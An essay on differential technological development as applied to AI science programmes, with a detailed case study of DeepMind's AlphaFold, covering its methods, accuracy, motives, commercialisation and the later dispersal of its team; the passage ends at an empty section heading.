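# Science and mathematics AI programmes as a choice about which capabilities come first

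## Why the order in which AI capabilities arrive might matter

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also run programmes in science and mathematics. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems. OpenAI has a group that works with scientists, and Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and the non-profit organisation LawZero have comparable programmes or plans. Developers tend to present this work as the most beneficial use of AI.

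The claim that AI should be applied to science can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that science is a good use of AI, as it would be of any powerful tool. The stronger reading is that AI's scientific capabilities should arrive before some of its others, because people will be safer or better off if they do. (A capability is something an AI system can reliably do, such as predicting a protein's shape or finding a flaw in a piece of software.) The stronger reading draws on an argument about dangerous technologies that is older than any of these programmes.

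### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban will probably not stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban can be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could consume the living world after a single breach. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they appear. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

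*Differential Technology Development*, a later book chapter by Anders Sandberg, treats encryption as a clear case in which order matters. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer can, and a fully developed one could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Cryptographers are working on codes that should withstand such a machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine is fifteen years away and that replacing the world's encryption takes ten. If the replacement starts now, it ends five years before the machine arrives. If it starts in eight years, it ends three years too late, and during those three years anyone who owns the machine can read nearly everything. Both cases end with the same two technologies and differ only in the gap between their arrival dates. A policy can therefore help by bringing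 the protection forward or delaying the danger, but bringing both forward by the same number of years leaves the gap unchanged.

The idea had circulated for years in a fairly small community before Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) recast it for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. Sandbrink and colleagues ask how one technology affects the risk from another, whereas Bostrom broadly divided technologies into dangerous and beneficial. A technology is risk-increasing if it does insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power station. A defensive technology protects people from the risky one without changing it, as seat belts do. A substitute provides much the same benefit at less risk, as solar panels do compared with coal.

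Solar power is also the best evidence that people can change relative timing on purpose. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Ten doublings at that rate bring the price down to roughly a tenth. Persistent interest kept the technology going while it could not compete on cost, and each sale made the next one cheaper. Solar power is an easy case, though, because hardly anyone doubted that the panels were less harmful than what they replaced.

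Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach depends on somebody being able to foresee what a technology will do, and on somebody being able to change when it arrives relative to others. They find that both conditions sometimes hold, and they offer the approach as one of several ways to think about governing innovation. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps both conditions but gives the approach a new name.

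Foresight is the weaker of the two. In the 1960s, Sandberg recounts, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it, and American engineers later drew on the translated book for the stealth bomber. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, adds that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive, each finding the answer obvious. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Nielsen does not abandon the idea, but he wonders whether the category is defined well enough to guide funding, and he recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing what belongs in it.

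### From technology in general to AI

Bostrom argued in 2002 for hurrying the development of superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, so that it arrives before nanotechnology. He thought superintelligence could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Later writing on AI also argues that if one capability helps with the dangers of another, but the second does not help with the dangers of the first, the helpful one should come first. Nielsen objects that Bostrom's argument fails if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

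Later writers mostly apply the idea within AI, favouring some capabilities over others. In AI alignment, where researchers try to build systems whose goals do not conflict with human interests, Sandberg finds a clear wish to advance safety methods ahead of raw capability. The obstacle is dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a criminal break in, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offence as well. In such a case the defensive capability cannot arrive first, because it is also the offensive one. Whether defenders use it before harmful uses spread can still vary, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out.

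The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American innovation policy think tank, argues in its 2025 essay *Preparing for Launch* that AI progress is path-dependent, meaning that where and in what order people build capabilities may matter as much as which ones they build. One reason is that the strongest models are general-purpose and so have many possible good and bad applications. Another is that many offensive capabilities have a defensive side, and whichever side developers build first could decide whether a new risk turns into harm. IFP adds that AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful, as in protein design, or where progress doesn't depend on slow physical processes, as in writing algorithms. Changing these conditions, for instance by opening up scientific data that sit unused on government agencies' drives, might reverse the order in which an offensive capability and its defensive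 counterpart arrive.

The value of a head start depends on the field. IFP thinks that accelerating defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can deploy new tools quickly. A head start seems to help less in parts of biology, because an engineered virus could spread faster than vaccines can be rolled out. IFP would also restrict some capabilities there, and it favours screening by DNA synthesis firms of both the sequences ordered and the customers ordering them.

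The support for this argument is historical. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, delivered a vaccine in nine months, which IFP puts at more than ten times the normal speed. This shows that a government can speed up one defensive technology when it has money and a reason. It is weaker evidence about AI, where the same training run may produce both the defensive tool and the weapon. IFP's own remarks on prediction are also a reason not to be too confident about steering. Google's language research, meant to improve search and sell advertisements, led to the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's leading models, and the chips that train them descend from video game hardware. Nobody trying to influence the order of AI capabilities in those years would have known that either mattered.

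IFP criticises Bostrom's original idea for considering only risk and neglecting the harm done by slow progress. It cites a list by the global-health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen of missing medical technologies, including better malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Bostrom's definition included beneficial technologies in general, but IFP is right that a sequence can be better because benefits come earlier and not only because dangers come later. Still, a reason to have vaccines sooner is not a reason to put them first, because a developer could speed up vaccines and everything else together. To make a claim about order, someone has to say that vaccines should come before something else and accept that the other thing will wait.

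Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has explored this question in the most depth. Its paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. In one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace, and people face superintelligence with the institutions they have now. In another, AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they have better tools when the harder problems come. The researchers judge the sudden path unusually dangerous and suggest that people might avoid it by speeding up uses of AI that contribute less directly to superintelligence. They present the idea that people can change the order as a conjecture ("it might be pretty malleable") and add that few people have studied the question.

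In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that an international AI project limit capabilities that pose major risks, permit those that are generally beneficial, and encourage those that help people handle the risks from the rest. Other proposals would bring all training above some threshold of computing power inside the project. MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous.

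MacAskill puts AI research automation, the use of AI to develop further AI, at the top of the dangerous group. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, progress could become extremely fast. Controllable systems might then quickly give way to uncontrollable ones, and whoever has a small lead might turn it into a decisive one. So the international project would have a monopoly on training that is both above the computing threshold and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, subject to audits. The encouraged group consists of AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education, which he collectively calls "artificial wisdom". Governments could speed up the development of these capabilities with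 grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy.

Most medicine and nearly all mathematics, however valuable, would not count as "helpful" in MacAskill's scheme, because he uses the word for capabilities that help in responding to the risks of rapid AI progress. His example of a merely permitted capability is AI for cancer screening. The word "science" is also too broad to show where a programme falls in the scheme. Forethought's 2025 list of possible transformations puts both faster medical research and the automation of AI research under the heading "scientific", although MacAskill would permit the first and restrict the second. A developer that announces a focus on science has not yet indicated which of the two it means to advance.

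MacAskill calls the note work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he names two difficulties. Regulators might miss some dangerous capabilities, and outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by fine-tuning it (giving it a further, smaller round of training). A reader of the note added that it is hard to draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill responds to concerns about vagueness in general by noting that the law punishes financial fraud without listing every form it can take. That approach works best when there are few actors and inspectors can watch them closely, which he expects, given the cost of training runs of that size.

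### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Much of the difficulty depends on whether a developer is building a narrow or a general-purpose AI system. A narrow system performs one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks, and improving it does not enable it to write software or argue. A general-purpose model, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT series, is trained on a broad range of text, computer code and other data, and the same model can summarise a biology paper, check a proof and write a program.

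Ordering looks easier with narrow systems because each one is a separate project. A developer can put staff and computing power into protein structure this year and leave another system for later, which can widen the gap between their arrival dates, as happened in the encryption example. MacAskill has narrow systems in mind when he hopes that superintelligence of the kind that already exists in chess and Go will arrive in his helpful fields before more general or more dangerous systems appear. With a general-purpose model, the dates tend to move together. If a developer trains its model to reason through longer chains of steps to improve its chemistry, the model will probably also get better at writing code, which is a large part of AI research.

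The difference between narrow and general systems is one of degree. A narrow system can be dangerous by itself, and IFP mentions the worry that terrorists could use AI-based biological design tools to make a virus. Methods and staff also move from narrow projects to general ones. The developer of a general-purpose model, meanwhile, keeps some control over the order of capabilities after training, since it can make the model refuse certain requests, release it to a few trusted users first, or train it further in one field. Refusals and restricted release change who can use a capability and when, but the capability still exists, which matters if someone steals the model or a rival soon builds the same thing. How far developers can advance one capability ahead of the others in practice is an empirical question.

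Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the choice of order will matter more as AI does more of the work of research. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he reasons that when building things becomes easy, difficulty no longer determines what people build first, but projects still differ in value, so the order becomes more a matter of choice. However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that safety is harder to measure than capability, so automated research may speed up safety less, and the default order under automation could then be the wrong one.

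### Three kinds of reason, and four questions

A developer may give any of three kinds of reason for working on science, and often gives more than one in the same speech.

A mission reason holds that the programme serves the organisation's stated purpose or benefits humanity. A commercial reason rests on revenue, customers, recruitment, reputation or competition. For example, a drug company may pay for the system, or the prospect of a famous result may attract good researchers. An ordering reason holds that one capability should arrive before another because that sequence makes the outcome safer or better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has come close to giving an ordering reason in remarks about keeping AI in the laboratory for longer. A programme can have all three kinds of reason, and a commercial motive does not make an ordering reason false. But an ordering reason implies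 that something else should come later, whereas a mission reason is consistent with pursuing every capability at full speed.

Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the developer compare capabilities, naming one that should come ahead of another?
2. Does it give timing as the reason for the programme?
3. Does it say that the sequence lowers a risk or raises a benefit?
4. Did it hold anything back, or move money, staff or computing power, in line with what it said?

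A company's conduct does not always show whether it has a view about the order in which capabilities should arrive. It may delay a product because the product does not work yet, or because a rival's launch has made the timing awkward, and such a delay is not evidence that the company was concerned about order. A company may also sincerely hold a view about the best order but be unable to act on it while its competitors press ahead.

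A company can promote AI for science without taking a position on which capabilities should come first. An invented mission statement might read: "Our purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. That is why we are bringing our best models to the scientists who are working to end disease." The speaker names no capability that should wait and doesn't give timing as a reason for the work. The statement would make equal sense if the company planned to launch a hacking tool on the same day. The promised benefit comes from the science and would be there in any sequence. If the company hired two hundred biologists, that would show it takes the science seriously, but it would bear on order only if the money came out of another capability's budget, and the statement gives no sign of that.

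In an invented example of an ordering statement, a company says, "We will finish our system for designing vaccines before we train any model that could help design a virus, because a world that already has the vaccines can survive the mistake of releasing such a model. We have moved a third of our computing power to the vaccine project and postponed the next general model until it is done." The statement compares two capabilities, gives their timing as the reason, and explains how the sequence lowers a risk, so the first three answers are yes. The fourth depends on whether the computing power moved, whether the general model waited, and for how long, and outsiders may not get to see the records that would show this. If the company trained the general model on its old schedule under another name, its stated reason would have had no effect on the order.

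## AlphaFold: predicting protein structures

AlphaFold is a useful first case because most of its history is over. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, took up protein structure in 2016 and had largely solved the problem it set itself by 2020. It gave the predictions away, Google's parent company Alphabet built a drug business on the same research, and by the summer of 2026 most of the scientists had moved to other work. (The laboratory became Google DeepMind in 2023, when Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain.)

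### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the chain settles into the shape with the least free energy, roughly the most stable one. If so, the order of the amino acids fixes the shape, and it should be possible to work out the shape from the order alone.

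A typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, as Hassabis (2024) noted in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, and trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet real proteins fold within milliseconds, so Hassabis infers that something in the physics must guide the chain towards its final shape. DeepMind bet that a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical settings, could pick up this guidance from examples.

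Experimenters can determine a protein's shape directly, for instance with an electron microscope, but a single protein can take months or years. After decades they had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, while biologists knew billions of protein sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experiments covered only 17 per cent of the residues (the amino acids in a protein chain).

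*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper on AlphaFold 2, describes two approaches that computational biologists had already tried. Simulating the physical forces takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins. Looking for clues in a protein's evolutionary history worked better, but it usually fell well short of experimental accuracy unless the structure of a closely related protein was already known. AlphaFold 2 mostly continues the evolutionary approach, with some geometry built into the network.

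### How AlphaFold 2 works

The user gives the program a protein's amino acid sequence. The program searches databases for similar sequences, often from other species, and stacks them in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. If a related protein already has a known structure, the program can use that too.

The alignment is valuable because evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in it. Suppose positions 20 and 85 of a protein are far apart on the chain but touch once it folds. A mutation at position 20 may spoil the contact, and the protein is more likely to keep working if position 85 changes as well. Over millions of years, the columns for 20 and 85 will tend to vary together. A program can detect this pattern and use it as a hint that the two positions touch, even if nobody has determined the protein's structure.

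AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table of residue pairs, with a row and a column for every residue, so a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 cells. Each cell holds the information the network has so far about two residues. Both tables pass through 48 successive blocks of a component that DeepMind named the Evoformer. The blocks rely mainly on attention, an operation that updates each item by weighing how much the other items matter to it. Attention is also the core of the transformer, and Fortune (2025) compares AlphaFold with ChatGPT, whose transformer learned from text to produce the next word, while AlphaFold's learned from known structures and related sequences to produce a shape.

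In every block, patterns across the columns of the alignment update the pair table, and the pair table influences which columns the network compares next. Earlier work had passed the evolutionary information to the pair table only once.

The pair table also has to be geometrically consistent. Distances in proteins are measured in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 11 Å from C. In general, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C). The network therefore updates the cell for A and C using the cells for A and B and for B and C, with every other residue serving as B. These triangular updates make the inequality easy to learn but don't force the table to obey it exactly.

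The structure module turns all this into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms and starts with every triangle in the same position and orientation. Then it repeatedly computes a shift and a turn for each triangle, using a form of attention that takes account of where the triangles are in space. The triangles need not stay joined in a chain at this stage, so the network can correct one stretch of the protein without bending the rest to keep the chain connected. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the parts that stick out from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects impossible bonds, though this does not make the prediction more accurate.

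The whole network then runs again on its own output, a step DeepMind calls recycling. Some proteins hardly need it. Jumper and colleagues tracked the predicted structure of one CASP protein, LmrP, and found that the network had both parts of the protein right early on. For Orf8, a coronavirus protein, the predicted structure changed several times and was right only near the end of the process.

DeepMind trained the program by comparing its predictions with structures from the Protein Data Bank. To calculate the main measure of error, it aligned the predicted and true structures at each residue in turn and measured how far every atom was from its correct position, with a cap on how much any one distance could count. DeepMind also used a trained version of the network to predict structures for around 350,000 sequences with no known structure. It then trained the network from scratch on the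 high-confidence predictions together with the real structures. Adding these predictions improved accuracy considerably.

AlphaFold gives every residue in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score, called pLDDT, estimates how well the distances around that residue would match those in an experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy. On their fitted line, a chain with a score of 90 had an expected accuracy of about 88.6. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, an early 2023 interview in Scientific American, Hassabis said that biologists should be able to tell which parts of a prediction to rely on without understanding machine learning. A low score can also be informative, because it may mark a stretch of the protein that has no fixed shape.

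### How accurate it was

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, held in mid-2020. The computational biologist John Moult co-founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently determined but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers.

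One way to score an entry is to lay the predicted backbone over the measured one, take the distance d between the two positions of each residue, and compute the root-mean-square deviation, √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/n]. Jumper and colleagues give this figure for the best-fitting 95 per cent of residues, which keeps a loose end of the chain from dominating the result. Across 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that fold more or less independently), AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), and the next best method had 2.8 Å. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) reports a summed score from the contest's website, on which AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1.

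Eighty-seven domains is a small sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on 3,144 chains from structures deposited after the training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median error rose to 1.46 Å. These were whole chains, in which a slight mistake in the relative position of two domains produces a large error. Still, Hassabis, in his Nobel slides, put the critical threshold for usefulness to experimenters at an average error below 1 Å, and by this measure more than half of the chains missed it.

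The slides also say the CASP organisers declared the problem solved. Moult's words in 2020 were "largely solved", and Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) points out that this applied to one benchmark. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins. The programs also cannot model a protein inside a cell, a gap that Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* counts among the largest remaining.

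### AlphaFold 3 and what followed

Proteins mostly act by binding to something else. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of these combinations. It accepts proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands, which are small molecules that bind to a protein, as most drugs do. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain the changes in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The new network does much less processing of the alignment, using only four blocks. A simpler component, the pairformer, replaces the Evoformer and works mainly on the pair table.

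AlphaFold 3 also drops the structure module, with its rigid triangles, because that module suited amino acids but not chemistry in general. It uses diffusion instead, a method familiar from image generators. In training, the network receives atom positions scrambled with random noise and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. With diffusion, the network began to produce false, neat-looking structure in regions that have none. Abramson and colleagues reduced this fault by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which draws such regions as long loose loops.

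On a test set of 428 proteins with bound ligands, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position far more often than established docking programs did, even though only those programs were given the measured protein structure. To make the test fair, the developers trained a separate version on data that ended in September 2019. On ten RNA molecules from the 2022 CASP, AlphaFold 3 did better than the automatic methods but worse than the best entry with human help. Its antibody predictions improved greatly, but those figures come from picking the top-ranked prediction out of runs from 1,000 random starting points, when the usual number is five. Like its predecessor, AlphaFold 3 is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), describes the gains since AlphaFold 2 as marginal.

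DeepMind has since built other biological systems, including AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, which assess genetic mutations, and AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Isomorphic Labs has its own drug-design engine, and outside groups have written their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Hassabis's longer-term aim is to simulate a whole cell accurately enough that researchers can run experiments on the simulation before going to the laboratory.

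### How DeepMind chose the problem

According to Hassabis, AlphaFold began more or less the day after DeepMind's team returned from Seoul in 2016, where its program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at the board game Go. He discussed what to do next with David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and felt it was time to try a hard scientific problem. Protein folding had been on his list of suitable problems since the 1990s.

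He has said several times, in nearly the same words, that a suitable problem has an enormous number of possible answers, a clear objective that lets a program tell a better answer from a worse one, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator that can produce some. Go and protein structure prediction both met these conditions. But these are conditions for success, and many unimportant or harmful projects would meet them too.

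DeepMind looks for important problems that it calls root nodes. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus* with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis pictures knowledge as a tree in which solving certain problems opens up whole branches of further research. Protein folding was one of these because solving it could help drug discovery and the study of disease. In *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving* (Iannaccone, 2025), Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, defines a root node more strictly, as a problem that scientists agree would be transformative to solve and that conventional methods will not solve within five to ten years. The time condition keeps DeepMind away from problems that others are about to solve anyway, where a large effort would make little difference.

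Both explanations date from years after the choice. The 2021 paper gives a plainer reason, that experiments are slow and biologists have far more sequences than structures. *Using AI to accelerate scientific discovery* (2023), slides that Hassabis prepared for the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cites the age of the problem, the labour of the experiments and uses such as plastic-eating enzymes, a better malaria vaccine and drugs for neglected diseases. One slide says that AI must be built safely and for everyone's benefit, but none suggests that protein prediction should come before some other AI capability, or that some other capability should wait for it.

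DeepMind also had a reputational reason for choosing protein structure. Moult thinks it picked the problem because it could clearly show the world and itself whether it had succeeded. Hassabis has made a similar point, calling AlphaFold the proof that AI could improve human health, which he says was the first thing he wanted to use AI for. Kohli told Fortune that AlphaFold had proved AI could contribute to science and not merely make money for technology companies.

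The first AlphaFold won its CASP round in 2018, but about six months later Hassabis concluded that it would never be accurate enough for experimenters, and he had the team start over. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one.

DeepMind's founding slogan was behind all this. Speaking in Cambridge in March 2025, Hassabis recalled it as "step 1 – solve Artificial Intelligence, step 2 – use it to solve everything else", as reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*. The slogan puts general intelligence first, with cures, clean energy and the rest following from it. Someone who wanted beneficial narrow systems to arrive before powerful general ones would have reversed the steps.

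AlphaFold fits the slogan awkwardly, since it solved one of the problems under step 2 long before anyone had finished step 1. Hassabis has described it both as a goal and as a stage on the way to one. In the 2023 interview he said that games were never the end goal and that things like AlphaFold were. His Nobel slides place AlphaFold between the founding of DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and a closing description of AGI as the ultimate tool for understanding the universe. He told Fortune, in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), that AlphaGo, AlphaFold and now Gemini were waypoints towards larger goals such as building AGI or ending disease. He has also said, looking back, that he would have liked to do more work like AlphaFold first, but DeepMind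 did not give that as a reason for starting the project.

### A free database and a drug company

DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 and in 2021 opened a free database of its predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) estimate that this saved about a billion years of doctoral work. They evidently counted five years of a student's time for each structure and treated a prediction as equal to a measurement, which it isn't, so the figure is better taken as an indication of scale.

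DeepMind consulted more than 30 specialists in biosecurity and bioethics to make sure that the benefits outweighed the risks. Hassabis's Nobel slides list this consultation beside the free database and cite the 2021 paper, so it presumably concerned AlphaFold 2, not AlphaFold 3. Hassabis has said that AlphaFold can be used in reverse, starting from a desired shape and looking for a sequence that produces it. The risk is that someone could design a toxin this way, just as they could design a medicine. The slides do not record what the specialists advised or whether DeepMind changed anything as a result.

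Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021, the year the database opened. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026), its purpose is to commercialise AlphaFold. Hassabis, who became its chief executive while still running DeepMind, told Fortune that drug discovery had always been the idea behind AlphaFold, but that a protein's structure is only a small part of that work. A new drug takes about ten years to develop on average, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail, so Isomorphic also builds systems to predict where a candidate will bind and what it will do there.

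AlphaFold 3 was a different kind of product from AlphaFold 2 because it could predict how a protein binds to other molecules, which are often potential drugs. Isomorphic also employed some of the main developers. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Researchers could use the system through a free web server, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* (2025) reports that the limit was 30 predictions at the time of its study. Many scientists protested in an open letter to the journal that outsiders could not properly check or build on a method without its code. Later in 2024 DeepMind released the code for running the model and gave academic researchers access to the trained weights, the numerical settings that the network had learned. The restrictions had a fairly clear commercial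 motive, since predicting how drugs bind is central to Isomorphic's business.

Scientific American reported in August 2026 that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google too, because AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. Hassabis defended the commercial side in the Fortune interview, saying that Google has to earn enough to pay for research and for free tools like AlphaFold.

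Isomorphic has not given away its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, which it keeps for its own programmes and those of its partners, including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. In February 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes under way. In May Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $2.1 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital, with investors including Alphabet and state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain. European Biotechnology Magazine's *Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1B for AI-enabled drug discovery drive* puts its earlier fundraising at $600 million. Only one biotechnology company had raised more in a single round, according to BioSpace, which also noted that Isomorphic had not yet disclosed a drug candidate. Hassabis had hoped for the first clinical trials by about the end of 2026. Some scientists doubt the larger promise of curing disease this way.

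In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team. Most of the researchers had moved to projects based on Gemini, to other scientific work such as enzyme design and fusion, or to Isomorphic, and nearly a quarter had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had joined a group set up to improve Google's coding models before he announced his move to Anthropic. Kohli told the Financial Times that the old strategy of concentrating on grand challenges had "evolved" and that DeepMind was now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists in general. Moult and Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group pioneered some of the methods that AlphaFold drew on, were not surprised that DeepMind had left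 a finished project. In August Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind and became Alphabet's chief scientist, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic, as AFP reported in *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

### What AlphaFold has done for research

DeepMind counted more than a million AlphaFold users in May 2023, two million by the end of 2024 and three million in November 2025. Hassabis told Fortune that three million researchers use it every day, but the company's own figure is for everyone who has ever used it. User counts show that a tool is popular and easy to access, but they are weak evidence of how much it has improved research.

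*AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), an article for the system's fifth anniversary, cites what it calls an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab. The analysis found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more novel experimental structures, and that those structures were more likely to be unlike anything already known. Research linked to AlphaFold 2 was also twice as likely as typical work in structural biology to be cited in a clinical article. The anniversary article does not describe how the analysts chose the comparison group for the 40 per cent figure. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may already have been more productive, which would account for some of the difference. Comparing the same laboratories before and after adoption would address part of this problem, but would not account for laboratories that were expanding for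 other reasons.

If the result holds, AlphaFold's accurate predictions seem to have encouraged experiments, which is surprising because one might have expected them to replace experiments. For example, several groups had incomplete microscope data on the nuclear pore complex, a very large assembly of proteins in the membrane around the cell's nucleus, and they filled the gaps with AlphaFold's predictions. Hassabis admits that DeepMind had not necessarily foreseen this use, though it knew the system better than anyone. That it missed one of the system's main benefits is a small warning to anybody who hopes to steer technology by predicting its effects.

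Medical benefits are harder to find. AlphaFold has helped researchers working on a malaria vaccine and on the structure of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, but these are early steps towards treatments. Hassabis likes to think that it has brought drugs and cures forward by a few years, but concedes that the full effect may never become public because drug companies keep such work private.

### The four questions

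DeepMind did rank scientific problems when it chose this one. Hassabis and Manyika wrote in 2024 that protein folding topped the list of open scientific problems they wanted AI to tackle, and in the *Dædalus* conversation Hassabis called health, energy and the environment the most important near-term uses of AI. But these statements compare scientific problems with each other, or uses with each other. In the 2023 slides, the Nobel lecture and the *Dædalus* conversation, Hassabis does not say that protein prediction should come ahead of chatbots, coding or the automation of AI research, and the founding slogan puts general intelligence ahead of everything else.

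Timing affected the decision mostly because DeepMind thought by 2016 that its methods were good enough to move on from games. The root-node criterion goes a little further, since it gives a reason to solve some problems before others, namely that more benefit follows. But it applies only within science and gives no reason to hold back anything outside it. Hassabis did not claim that having AlphaFold early would make later AI safer. When he raised risk, he meant the risks of AI in general or, in the case of the specialists consulted, those of AlphaFold itself.

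For a time, DeepMind's capabilities arrived in the order that an advocate of differential development might have wanted. The AlphaFold database was open to everyone in 2021, and in the interview published in early 2023 Hassabis said that DeepMind was still holding back its language models while it checked how they could go wrong. However, he gave the language models' own faults as the reason, and he expected to release some of them that year. There is also little sign that AlphaFold took computing power from other work. The blogger couteiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices, which excludes failed attempts but is tiny by the standards of general-purpose models. The project did take years of work by some very able people, and when it was done several of them moved to Gemini and the coding group, where their work was much closer to AI research automation.

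## Hassabis's account of the order he would have preferred

Since 2025, Hassabis has described a history of AI that he would have preferred to the real one. In it, scientists build AGI slowly in the laboratory while specialised systems like AlphaFold lead to cures, new sources of energy and new materials. DeepMind never gave the order of AI capabilities as a reason for starting AlphaFold, but this account comes much closer to such a reason than anything it said when it chose to work on proteins.

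### How the account developed

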